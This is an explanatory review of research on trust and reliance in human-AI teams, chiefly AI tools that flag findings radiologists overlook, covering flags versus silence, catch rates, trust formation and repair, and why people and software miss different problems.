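# Trust in human–AI teams and the evidence for relying on AI to flag what people overlook

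## What does it mean to rely on an AI to flag what people overlook?

Many people now work with an AI system that examines the same material they do, such as a scan, a patient record, a program or a draft paper, and marks places that may need another look, to catch what the person missed. Research on whether this works draws on older studies of pilots and plant operators who work with automatic equipment, and on hospital medicine, where it is often possible to establish afterwards whether the person or the AI was right.

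In late 2019, a radiologist at a trauma centre in Melbourne reported no bleeding on a patient's head scan. Software that later checked the same scan flagged a small bleed at the right frontal lobe. A neuroradiologist reviewed the scan and also found the bleed. The hospital contacted the patient, who had suffered no lasting harm.

In *Retrospective analysis and prospective validation of an AI-based software* (2022), Zia, Fletcher and colleagues audited 2,916 scans. The software flagged 20 scans whose reports mentioned no bleeding, and a neuroradiologist judged nine to be real bleeds, ten to be false alarms and one to be unclear. Nobody rechecked the scans that both the report and the software had passed, so the audit showed how often the flags were right but not how many bleeds the software and the radiologist had both missed. Only a second phase, in which a neuroradiologist re-read all 1,446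 scans in a later batch, measured the software's own misses. Of the 1,226 scans the software had not flagged, 30 contained a bleed.

Ordinary work is much more like the audit than the second phase. A radiologist who opens a flagged scan usually finds out immediately whether the flag was right, but she seldom learns whether any of the unflagged scans should have been flagged. This missing feedback is the main difficulty in deciding how much to rely on such a system.

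### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) distinguishes trust from reliance, which people treat as the same thing in everyday speech. Trust is the attitude that someone or something will help a person reach a goal when she cannot be sure it will and stands to lose if it fails. Reliance is a behaviour, and a person relies on a flagging AI when she acts on its output, or on the lack of any output, instead of doing a full check herself.

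Lee and See place several steps between trust and reliance. Beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on it, and people act on that intention only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A survey at the Melbourne hospital shows how hard it is to infer trust from reliance. Nine of the 26 radiologists who responded never used the software. Distrust could be the reason, but the software also ran on separate computers away from most workstations, and the radiologists thought it solved a problem their department did not have. Conversely, a doctor with forty scans waiting may rely on software she only half trusts.

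Some researchers define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable, which is closer to action than an attitude is. *Trust Us*, a paper that compares the two most cited definitions, reconciles them by treating willingness as the result of weighing one's attitude against the risk one perceives.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the system performs. Lee and See add that trust can be more or less specific, since a person may trust a whole machine or only one of its functions. This matters for a flagging AI because it does two things for its user and may do one much better than the other.

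### Flags and silence

A flag is an output that marks an item as needing a person's attention. Silence is the absence of a flag on an item that the AI has examined. (Software that never received the scan also produces no flag, and a busy user may not notice the difference.)

A person can act on a flag by going back to the item and perhaps changing their mind, or rely on silence by searching less thoroughly or stopping sooner because no flag has appeared. Meyer (2004), in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, calls these responses compliance and reliance, respectively. Lee and See use "reliance" for both, so "acting on a flag" and "relying on silence" are less ambiguous.

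One laboratory study suggests that people judge an aid's silence partly by the accuracy of its alerts. In *Measures of Reliance and Compliance in Aided Visual Scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler (2013) gave people a visual search task with alerts, and varied separately how often the alerts were right and how often the silences were right. People's readiness to rely on silence depended on the accuracy of the alerts, but their readiness to act on an alert did not depend on the accuracy of the silences. The effect on reliance appeared in response times and in the cut-off people set for responding, but not in the confidence they reported. The task used simple yes-or-no cues in a laboratory, so the findings may not carry over to a radiologist's work.

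Karraz and Shahin (2026), in *MDEF-AI*, propose the term "AI Omission Trust" for the habit of treating the absence of an alert as positive evidence that a patient is safe, however often the system actually misses problems. This is a hypothesis they have not tested. They also argue that the resulting harm goes unnoticed because an incident record will show that a doctor missed something, but no AI output that contributed to it.

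That last claim is a little too strong, since software can record which cases it did not flag. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied a German breast-screening product that put a visible "normal" tag on scans it rated as clearly unsuspicious. Radiologists sent some of the tagged scans for further discussion anyway, and in the AI-supported group 20 of those women turned out to have cancer. A log like this shows where the AI failed to flag a cancer, but not whether the lack of a flag influenced a radiologist who also missed it.

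### What the rates measure

Scoring a person or an AI requires a reference standard, meaning the best available finding of which items contained a problem. This standard is rarely perfect. In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) used 3,902 head scans from a Stockholm hospital. They reviewed the images of all 385 scans on which a radiologist or a product had raised a suspicion, and counted the other 3,517 as clean without further review. A scan with a bleed that two radiologists and all three products missed would therefore have been counted as clean.

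Given a reference standard, sensitivity is the share of real problems that a person or an AI detects. Specificity is the share of problem-free items that the person or AI correctly leaves unflagged. *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), recommends that makers of detection aids report both measures for the doctors who use them. Prevalence is the share of items that contain a real problem. The conditional catch rate is the share of the real problems the person missed that the AI flags.

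Suppose an AI with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity examines 1,000 items, 20 of which contain a problem. It flags 18 of the 20 problems, along with 5% of the 980 clean items, which is 49 false flags.

| | AI flags | AI silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| No problem | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

A flag is therefore right 18 times in 67, or 27% of the time. It is still ample reason to look again, because it raises the chance of a problem from 2% to 27%, though 27% may look low for an AI with such good rates. Only 2 of the 933 unflagged items contain a problem, so the absence of a flag lowers the chance from 2% to about 0.2%.

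That 99.8% is high mostly because problems are rare. An AI that never flagged anything would still be right about 98% of the items. If 300 of the 1,000 items contained a problem, the same AI would miss 30 of them and leave 665 clean items unflagged, so an unflagged item would have a 4.3% chance of containing a problem, about twenty times as high as before.

The Melbourne figures show the same thing. Among emergency patients, 6.3% of scans showed a bleed. The software detected 82.1% of those bleeds, and 98.8% of the scans it didn't flag had no bleed. Among inpatients, 30.3% of scans showed a bleed. The software detected a larger share of them, 90.1%, but only 95.7% of the scans it didn't flag had no bleed. A user who judged the software only by how often its unflagged scans were free of bleeds would have trusted it more for emergency patients, where it missed a larger share of bleeds.

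Accurate flags are no better a guide to whether an AI's silences can be trusted. Suppose the manufacturer of the AI in the first example adjusts it to flag only near-certain problems, and sensitivity falls to 60% while specificity rises to 99.5%. It now raises 12 true flags and about 5 false ones. Roughly 70% of its flags are right, up from 27%, and users will probably find it much more pleasant to work with. But it also misses 8 problems, up from 2. Anyone who infers from the better flags that the silences are also more reliable, as participants in the experiment by Meyer and colleagues seem to have done to some extent, will trust the silences more when they should trust them less.

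None of these figures measures what the AI does with the items the person missed. Suppose a person examines the same 1,000 items as the first version of the AI, raises no false alarms, and finds 18 of the 20 problems. She and the AI have each missed 2. The table is the same whichever 2 the AI missed, but the conditional catch rate is 100% if they are different from hers, because the AI then flags both of the problems she missed, and zero if they are the same.

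The practical difference is large. The person has passed 982 items, 2 of which contain a problem, so the chance that any one of them hides a problem is 0.20%. In the lucky case, the AI flags both problems, so the items it doesn't flag carry no remaining risk. In the unlucky case, it misses both and leaves 933 items unflagged, each with a 0.21% chance of hiding a problem. The lack of a flag then gives her no reassurance, and all 49 flags on items she had passed are false.

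Real products fall between these extremes, and a product's sensitivity is a poor guide to where it falls. One of the three products in the Stockholm study detected 61% of all bleeds but only 13% of those the first radiologist had missed.

Published studies sometimes report something close to the conditional catch rate under another name. *Commercial AI Model Diagnostic Accuracy* (Andersson, Hansen and Wassélius, 2026) reports an "enhanced detection rate" of 18.8% for software that looks for blocked arteries in the brain. In 42 of the 224 positive examinations, the software found a blockage that radiologists had missed. This rate would rise if the radiologists missed more blockages, even if the software caught the same share of their misses.

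### Four arrangements

How much a person relies on the AI's flags and on their absence depends a good deal on where the AI enters the work. There are four usual arrangements, and real products often combine them.

In the simplest arrangement, the AI is a second reader, and the software displays its marks only after the person has finished her own examination. The FDA's guidance calls the matching study design sequential. The absence of an AI mark can't influence her first judgement, as long as she searches as hard as she would have done alone, and a record of that judgement shows what she missed. Radiologists in Melbourne came to work this way partly by accident, because the software was inconveniently placed and they consulted it after they had reviewed the scan. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a variant in which two radiologists read without seeing the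 AI's result, and a scan with a high AI score goes to a group discussion even if neither of them had picked it out.

The software can instead show its prompts during reading, so that the person sees what it has and hasn't marked while she is still searching. This saves a separate step but makes the AI's effect on her reading harder to measure. Khoruzhaya, Sakharova and colleagues (2025), in *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, examined 3,409 head scans from Moscow hospitals where radiologists could consult AI results as they wrote their reports. The radiologists missed 12 bleeds, all of which the AI had identified. We can't tell from this design how many bleeds they would have missed without the AI, or how often they stopped searching early because it had marked nothing.

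Under triage, the AI's output determines how many people look at an item. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish screening trial. In MASAI, mammograms with a low or intermediate risk score went to one radiologist, and those with a high score went to two. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists. The FDA's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022) describes devices that take triage further by identifying some patients as normal, so that no clinician interprets their images.

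The same arrangement exists outside medicine. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, checked the accuracy of 1,918 AI-written sentences by accepting an AI's verdict wherever its confidence was above a threshold and sending the remaining 280 to people. The combination was right 89.3% of the time, against 87.7% for the AI alone. But under this rule no person checks the 1,638 sentences the AI is confident about, so nobody catches its errors there. Of the four arrangements, triage relies most on the absence of a flag, because it builds that reliance into the workflow and leaves the individual reader little choice.

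The last arrangement is a background checker that interrupts only when it detects a possible error. The German product includes one, which its makers call a safety net. The radiologist reads the scan without AI marks. If she calls it unsuspicious but the software rates it highly suspicious, an alert outlines the suspect region, and she can accept or reject it. Eisemann and colleagues found that the alert appeared on 2,233 scans among the 260,739 women in the AI-supported group. Radiologists accepted it for 1,077 of them, and 204 of those women had breast cancer.

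Such a checker alerts only when it disagrees with a judgement the person has already made, so the 204 cancers are close to a direct count of those the AI caught after a person had judged the scan normal. The count may overstate the benefit somewhat, since two radiologists read each scan in the German programme and the other one might have found some of these cancers anyway. The count is also not enough to calculate a conditional catch rate, which requires the number of cancers that both the radiologists and the software missed, because those cancers produced no alert.

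## How does trust in an AI teammate form and change?

A new user trusts a flagging AI to some degree before seeing any of its flags, and that trust rises or falls with use. Much of the research on how this happens grew out of the older question of why one employee trusts another.

### Three models of trust

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, proposed that people judge a colleague's trustworthiness by ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill in the relevant domain. Benevolence is a wish to do good to the truster, apart from any selfish motive, and integrity is adherence to principles the truster accepts. In their example, an employee is deciding how far to trust a possible mentor. A capable, honest mentor with no attachment to her might tell others about the mistakes she confesses, and a kind mentor who doesn't understand the company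 could accidentally damage her career.

In this model, ability is specific to a domain. A colleague whom everyone trusts with technical analysis may be the wrong person to call an important customer, and software that finds bleeds well may be poor at finding fractures. The model also accounts for differences in people's general propensity to trust, which matters most before they know anything about the other party.

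Mayer and colleagues also distinguish trust from cooperation and predictability. An employee may cooperate with someone she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish that person for betraying her. By the same logic, a radiologist who opens every flag because her hospital requires it has not shown that she trusts the software. Employees can also predict that a boss will punish anyone who brings him bad news, but this doesn't make them willing to take a risk on him.

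It's debatable whether any of this applies to software. Mayer and colleagues limited their definition to parties whom the truster perceives as acting with volition, and a program that marks scans may not qualify. Lee and See avoid this problem by basing trust in automation on performance (what the system does and how reliably), process (how it works and whether its methods suit the situation) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether people are using it for that). These correspond roughly to ability, integrity and benevolence, but the good intentions belong to the designers, so a user can ask about purpose without assuming that the program cares about her.

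In one field study that Lee and See cite, operators adapting to new technology based their trust first on trial and error, then on understanding how it worked, and finally on something like faith. Trust tends to be volatile when it rests on only one of these bases rather than several. The user of a commercial scan reader usually has much of the first basis and little of the others, because she sees the flags but can't inspect the algorithm.

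Even so, people seem to react to something like integrity in an AI. *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance* reports an experiment in which two people worked on a simulated task with an AI teammate that was secretly a human confederate of the researchers. In each of three missions, the supposed AI did something either ethical or unethical. Unethical acts affected nearly every measure of trust, including people's confidence in the AI, their fear of it and how much they monitored it.

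The third model sorts trust into three layers by source. Hoff and Bashir (2015) describe it in "Trust in Automation", a review of experiments on the subject. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation and varies with culture, age and personality. Situational trust depends on the setting, including the workload, the risks, and the person's mood and confidence in their own skill. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the particular system. Some of it forms before first use, from the system's reputation and the person's experience with similar products, and the rest changes as the person works with the system. Pak (2017), in "Does the domain of technology impact user trust", calls this framework the most detailed account of how a technology's domain might affect trust in it.

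A radiologist might be inclined to trust machines, have forty scans waiting, have heard good things about an AI product from a colleague, and have seen its flags from last week turn out well. All three layers would then contribute to her trust. Only last week's flags are evidence she has gathered herself about this product, and that evidence covers only the scans it flagged.

Trusting people are not necessarily careless. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues that used a questionnaire to measure complacency towards automation. When the automation's reliability was constant, people who scored high detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for people who scored low. The result surprised the researchers. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do, but they present this as a hypothesis to investigate.

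### Does the label "AI" lower trust?

In *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates*, Georganta and Ulfert (2024) tested whether people trust a new teammate differently when it is described as an AI rather than a human. They asked 127 people to imagine belonging to a five-member team planning an author's book tour. The team's data analyst then moved to another project. The replacement was an AI for 59 participants and a human for the other 68, with otherwise identical profiles.

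On a five-point scale, participants rated the AI as less trustworthy (3.75 against 4.02). They also reported less affective trust, which rests on emotional ties and a belief that the other party cares (3.58 against 4.02). Cognitive trust, which rests on judgements of competence and reliability, was almost the same (4.24 against 4.28), and participants' choices about how the team should divide its tasks and handle a change of plan were also almost the same.

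Participants in this experiment read a profile that described a competent analyst, but they didn't work with either kind of teammate. The equal scores for cognitive trust may only mean that they believed the profile.

Georganta and Ulfert also ran two experiments in which people actually worked together. In *Would you trust an AI team member?* (2024), teams designed a fitness app over online chat, and in some teams one participant played the part of an AI. In the 247 two-member teams, people found the AI less trustworthy than a human partner and trusted it slightly less as a result. An additional analysis showed lower cognitive trust in the AI (3.95 against 4.25) and no clear difference in affective trust, the reverse of the book-tour result. In the 106 three-member teams, the researchers found no difference in either kind of trust or in trust in the team as a whole.

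Three experiments found three different patterns, which suggests that the label has a small effect at most, and that the effect depends on the setting. The experiments also provide little evidence about software that makes mistakes, because a person typed the AI's messages.

Other people's opinions of the AI appear to matter more. *You, Me, and the AI* (Erengin, Briker and De Jong, 2025) reports an online experiment with people who had work experience, followed by an observational study in which participants with money at stake dealt with an embodied AI. In both, a human teammate's trust in the AI strongly predicted the participant's own. The relationship disappeared when participants saw the human teammate as less trustworthy. *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams* (Duan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 36 people who had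 worked in three-member teams that included an AI, also reports that the spread of trust or distrust depends on whether the person spreading it seems trustworthy.

If a respected senior radiologist in a department that adopts a flagging product says the flags are good, her colleagues will probably believe her. But her opinion rests on the same kind of experience as theirs, and she hasn't seen what the software failed to flag either. Word of mouth can help because a missed bleed may come to light only once in several years for any one radiologist, while a department of thirty will hear of several. But these stories don't include the total number of bleeds, so a listener still can't tell whether the software misses one in fifty or one in three.

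### How people judge an AI where they can't check it

An AI that flags what people overlook is most useful where the user's own judgement fails, which is also where the user is least able to judge the AI. Zhang, Lee and Carter (2022), in *You Complete Me*, studied a version of this problem in online experiments where people identified objects with help from an AI assistant. The assistant's expertise ranged from completely overlapping with the participant's to perfectly complementing it. Participants could tell where the assistant was and wasn't an expert, and they adjusted their reliance in ways that improved the team's performance. Embracing language in the assistant's explanations also increased reliance, while distancing language reduced it.

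Zhang and colleagues gave their participants feedback on performance, but Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) gave none in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*. They recruited 300 people and showed half of them shapes and the other half animals. Some items were familiar, such as a circle or a horse. Others were obscure animals, such as the markhor, or invented shapes with names like "Scleratice". A simulated AI named each item, and participants said whether they thought it was right. Their judgments were correct 99.7% of the time for familiar shapes and 90.4% for familiar animals, but no better than chance for unfamiliar items of either kind.

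Participants used familiar items to judge the AI on unfamiliar ones. When the AI had just named a familiar item correctly, the odds that they would accept its answer on the next unfamiliar item were 1.62 times as high for shapes and 1.56 times as high for animals.

It is reasonable to judge an AI on unfamiliar items by its accuracy on familiar ones, just as someone who finds errors in a guidebook's account of her own town has reason to doubt what it says about other towns. But this rule works only as far as accuracy on familiar items goes together with accuracy on unfamiliar ones, and Pareek and colleagues point out that it produces unwarranted trust or distrust when the two differ. The difference may be large for an AI that flags what people overlook. A radiologist who reads a scan before seeing the AI's marks can check whether it also found the bleeds she found. If it marked 45 of her 50,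 she may conclude that it detects about 90% of bleeds, but the ones she saw are likely to be the easier ones. One of the Stockholm products did far worse on the bleeds the first radiologist had missed than on bleeds in general, and nothing in that radiologist's daily work would have revealed the gap.

### Losing trust after errors, and regaining it

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found a pattern across several forecasting experiments that they named "algorithm aversion". Participants chose whether their pay would depend on forecasts by a statistical model or by a human, who was sometimes the participant. Those who had first watched the model perform, and so had seen it make errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human. Participants seemed to lose confidence in the model over errors they would forgive in a person.

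Later research has narrowed the finding. In a 2018 follow-up, the same three researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. In "Algorithm Appreciation", Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that ordinary people often gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. This preference was weaker among experts and when the alternative was the participant's own estimate. The two bodies of work are compatible, since most of Logg and colleagues' participants hadn't seen the algorithm fail. People may well favour an algorithm at first and turn against it after seeing it make mistakes.

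Pareek and colleagues measured how trust in an AI changed as its accuracy fell and recovered. Each participant went through three phases of ten items, and the AI was right on 80% of the items in the first phase, 20% in the second and 80% in the third. From the first phase to the second, average trust on a seven-point scale fell from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals. Trust only partly recovered when accuracy improved in the third phase, and one participant said the AI would have to "re-earn my trust".

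Before the third phase, four-fifths of participants also read one of four messages from the AI: an apology, a denial of fault, a promise to do better or a notice that its model had been updated. The update notice worked best, leaving trust about 0.7 points higher than no message did and above its original level. An apology came second and a denial last. The AI was equally accurate in all five groups, so the differences came from the messages alone. This should worry anyone who hopes trust will track performance, because users of commercial software receive update notices all the time and usually can't tell what has changed.

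The experiment also fits Hoff and Bashir's layers fairly well. A participant's general tendency to trust automation predicted her trust after the first phase. After the second phase, it no longer had a detectable effect once the researchers controlled for first-phase trust. The effect reappeared in the third phase, but only for animals, so disposition can still affect trust after experience begins.

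Pareek's participants were online volunteers who spent about 14 minutes on the task. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) studied people with more skill and more reason to care. In two quiz tournaments, 23 experienced trivia players formed nine teams and chose AI teammates from a pool of 16 agents, built mostly on language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These models are well behind current ones, so the results are better evidence about the players than about AI.

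In one part of each game, an AI teammate could buzz in and answer without asking anyone. A wrong answer barred the team from the rest of the question and could also cost it points. The humans could respond by muting the AI. In one game, a clue mentioned a large-headed man with a multi-coloured top hat, and an AI buzzed in with "Willy Wonka" at 90% confidence. The answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the AI.

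Gor and colleagues estimated in hindsight when each team should have muted its AI. Teams muted too late in 73% of cases, after the AI may already have lost them points. They muted too early in 18%, by 9.8 questions in a game of twenty, and at the best time in only 9%. These players were more often slow to give up on a poor AI than quick to abandon a good one, so algorithm aversion wasn't the usual pattern. Muting too early was the larger mistake when it happened, though. Eight of the nine teams still scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AIs active, and teams captured 79% of the gain available with perfect hindsight.

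The players also learned to pick the better agents, especially in the tournament they played in person, even though they knew the agents only by nicknames and received no record of past performance. In another part of the game, two AI teammates suggested answers, and the players had to choose between them when the two disagreed. The share of correct choices rose from 27.1% to 75.0% over the rounds.

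A trivia tournament is a nearly ideal place to learn this because every question has an answer and players find out within seconds whether a buzz was right. They can also tell when an AI has let a question pass without buzzing. A radiologist whose AI flags possible problems gets feedback that good on the flags, but almost none on the cases the AI doesn't flag. The user of the AI in the earlier table would see all 49 of its false flags, but she would see the 2 problems it missed only if she found them herself. If people lose trust because of the errors they see, nearly all of her lost trust will come from false flags, and she will lose hardly any trust in an AI that rarely raises false flags, even if it misses far more problems.

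### What forty flags can teach

Suppose a radiologist uses a background checker like the one in the German screening product, which alerts her only about scans she has already passed as normal. Over some months it raises 40 flags, and 36 turn out to be right. Suppose too that she started with a uniform prior, meaning she treated every accuracy from 0% to 100% as equally likely. Her best estimate of the flags' accuracy after seeing *r* right flags out of *n* is then (*r* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which here is 37/42, or about 88%. There is a 95% chance that the true figure lies between roughly 77% and 96%.

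The AI has flagged 36 of the problems she missed. To calculate its conditional catch rate, she would have to divide 36 by the total number of problems she missed, which she doesn't know.

| Problems she missed in total | AI flagged | AI also missed | Conditional catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 36 | 4 | 90% |
| 72 | 36 | 36 | 50% |
| 360 | 36 | 324 | 10% |

In every row, she has seen 40 flags, of which 36 were right. If she also began with a uniform prior about the catch rate, and has no idea how many problems she misses, she should still believe that the catch rate could be almost anything, as she did on the first day. After 400 flags, 360 of them right, she would know that the flags are right between about 87% and 93% of the time, but she would know no more about the catch rate than before.

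She could roughly estimate the AI's catch rate if she knew how many problems readers like her usually miss. If a study of similar readers suggested that she had probably missed about 72 problems over the period, 36 correct flags would point to a catch rate near 50%. She could not have estimated the number of missed problems from her own work alone.

Some missed problems surface later, when a patient comes back with worse symptoms or a scan done for another reason shows what the first reader overlooked. This can take years, and the patient may go to a different hospital. Other problems never surface, because a small bleed heals by itself or nobody connects the later illness with the earlier scan.

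The few shared misses that do surface can mislead her more than if none did. Suppose she missed 56 problems, and the AI flagged 36 of them and missed the other 20. Its true catch rate is 64%. If she later learns of one in ten of the shared misses, she will know of 2. Her record will then look complete, with 36 caught and 2 missed, and give a catch rate of 95%. The misses she learns of are also likely to be the most serious or the fastest to develop, so they are a poor sample of the rest.

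### How a novice can check an expert

Philosophers have studied a version of this problem with human experts. In "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?" (2001), Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree about something she doesn't understand. He listed five kinds of evidence she might use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), signs of bias or self-interest, and the experts' track records.

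Goldman argues that a novice can judge an expert's track record even if she can't assess the expert's claims when they are made, because she may be able to check some of them later. She can't follow the calculations behind an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse, but she can go outside on the day and look. Similarly, someone who knows nothing about air conditioners can tell whether hers runs after a technician has worked on it. Enough successes of this kind give her grounds to trust the expert on claims she still can't check.

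A flag fits this argument well because recognising a problem is often much easier than finding it. The radiologist had passed the scan without knowing there was a bleed in the right frontal lobe. The flag shows her where to look, and she can usually decide within a minute whether it is correct.

But this argument depends on the radiologist being able to recognise a correct flag. Pareek's participants couldn't tell whether the AI had named a markhor correctly, however long they looked at it. A radiologist who wrongly rejects a flag will count it as a false alarm, and her estimate of the AI's accuracy will fall when it should have risen. The count of 36 correct flags out of 40 is reliable only if something better than her own second look, such as a specialist's review or a follow-up scan, decided which flags were right.

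An AI's silence is much harder to check than a flag. When the AI raises no flag on a scan, this suggests at most that nothing on the scan needs attention, which gives the clinician no particular place to look. She could search the whole scan again, but if she missed a problem the first time, she may well miss it again for the same reason. She may learn that the AI should have flagged something if the patient returns, but she can hardly ever confirm that it was right not to, because a patient who doesn't return may be healthy, may have gone elsewhere, or may not be ill enough yet.

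Goldman's point about track records also assumes that someone who is right about checkable claims is likely to be right about the others. An astronomer who predicts eclipses correctly probably understands orbits, which supports her other claims about them. An AI's correct flags don't give the same support for trusting its silence, since it may flag only the obvious problems. In an earlier book, *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986), Goldman distinguished a method's reliability, the proportion of its answers that are true, from its power, its capacity to produce true answers to the questions people want answered. A user who sees an AI's flags learns mainly about its reliability, but whether she should rely on its silence depends on its power.

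Some of the other evidence on Goldman's list is more useful here. Agreement counts as evidence if the sources are at least partly independent, so a second AI's silence would add little if both AIs had learned from similar scans. She can also learn a lot about what silence means before using the product, by reading the manufacturer's account of what it is for. Lee and See call this purpose. If the designers built it to find bleeds, its silence doesn't indicate whether there is a tumour.

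The remaining option is an appraisal by a third party who has gone back and checked the items the AI didn't flag, as the neuroradiologist in Melbourne did. The radiologists there could otherwise have used their software for years without learning how many bleeds it missed.

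## Why do people and AI systems miss different things, and when does the difference help?

Whether an AI can catch what a person misses depends on why each of them misses things. People often overlook obvious signs because their attention is elsewhere, and an AI is well suited to catching these. When a sign is so faint that a careful reader can barely make it out, the AI may miss it too.

### Why people miss things

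People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for targets in displays somewhat like airport baggage X-rays. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The researchers suggested that people give up each search sooner after a long run of empty displays.

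Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), had 20 young adults look for a tool among other objects, and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer. When 2% of displays contained a tool, people without the key missed 31% of the tools and people with it missed 10%. Many had apparently noticed the tool just after answering that there was none. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that such slips explain much in radiology, where a reader may spend a minute on one X-ray, and they cited a 2003 study that found no effect of rarity on radiologists. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites work in which trained radiologists and airport screeners missed more targets when targets were rare. In a study of 60 people, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind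 wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attributed most of these misses to drifting attention.

The effect is much larger for very rare targets. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches by people playing a baggage-screening game. Players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Architectural distortion, a sign of breast cancer in which breast tissue looks pulled out of its normal pattern, is rarer still, appearing in fewer than 0.05% of mammograms.

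People concentrating on one task can also miss something in plain view. In *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to look for small growths called nodules in five sets of lung scans. The last set included a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty radiologists didn't notice it, though eye tracking showed that most of them had looked straight at it. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes similar experiments in which the unexpected object was instead a medically important finding, such as a large breast mass.

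Finding one problem also makes people more likely to miss the next, an effect radiologists call satisfaction of search. *Why we still miss breast cancers* describes a 48-year-old woman with a cancer in her right breast. A later scan showed a second cancer in her left breast, and doctors who rechecked her mammogram found a sign of it that the first reading had missed.

In *Satisfaction of search*, Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect by hiding half-transparent faces in photographs of dense forest. Some photographs contained an obvious face, some a faint one and some both. Sixty people without medical training found 58.3% of the faint faces that appeared alone, but 48.1% of those that appeared alongside an obvious face. Eighteen radiologists found 68.5% and 50.0%, respectively.

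The untrained group also stopped searching earlier after a first find. When they missed a faint face, they had searched for an average of 16.5 seconds if it was the only face, but 12.8 seconds if they had already found an obvious one. Some earlier experiments didn't show people stopping early, and *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) reviews two other explanations. A first find may prime people to look for more of the same kind, or it may use up attention and memory they need for the rest of the search.

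In all these cases, the person failed to notice something, but radiologists also notice abnormalities and wrongly judge them harmless. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) write in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* that errors of interpretation make up as much as 74% of diagnostic errors in some kinds of imaging. An AI gives a radiologist something new to consider when it flags a spot she never looked at, but if she has already examined the spot and dismissed it, she learns only that the AI disagrees.

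### Why AI systems miss things

People can miss things because they get bored after a thousand clean scans or stop searching an image once they have found something, but software misses things for other reasons.

One reason an AI system misses things is that its makers built it to find something else. *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection* tested a product on 5,722 chest X-rays from the UK. Radiologists had reported a possible cancer on 3.0% of them, but only 59.1% of those reports mentioned a nodule. The rest described larger masses or signs such as a loss of lung volume, which the makers had not trained the software to find.

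Software also does worse on cases unlike those it learned from. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Lung Cancer Screening* (Megat Ramli, Aizuddin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies of AI that looks for nodules on chest X-rays. It reports that these systems often perform worse on groups of patients who differ from those in the training data. Sensitivity ranged from 56.4% to 95.7% across the studies. The systems did better on nodules larger than 2 cm and worse on hazy patches called ground-glass opacities. They also did worse in places where other structures can hide a nodule, such as where the airways and large blood vessels enter the lung.

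Missing context is another cause. Megat Ramli and colleagues list comparison with a patient's earlier X-rays as difficult for AI, whereas 58.5% of the radiologists' reports in the UK study mentioned one. A small shadow that has looked the same for five years is probably harmless, but an identical one that wasn't there last year may not be. Software that receives only today's image cannot tell them apart.

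### How often people and AI miss the same cancers

Signs that are hard for software to detect are often hard for people too. In 2025, a South Korean team published a study in the journal *Radiology* of the cancers that a commercial AI mammogram reader missed. They ran the software on mammograms from 1,082 women with 1,097 invasive breast cancers. Yee's *Particular breast cancer features contribute to AI-mammography misses* reports that the software missed 154 of the cancers, or 14%. These tended to be small and slow-growing. The researchers attributed 56 of the misses to dense breast tissue, which can hide a tumour, and 22 to a position outside the usual area of the breast. Another 12 involved architectural distortion. People may miss that sign because they rarely see it, and software may have had few examples to learn from, but the study didn't test either explanation.

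Radiologists could see many of the cancers the AI missed. Three radiologists who didn't know which cancers these were judged 61.7% of them suspicious enough to act on. One was a 1.1 cm tumour in a 42-year-old woman with no symptoms. All three radiologists called it suspicious, although dense tissue partly covered it.

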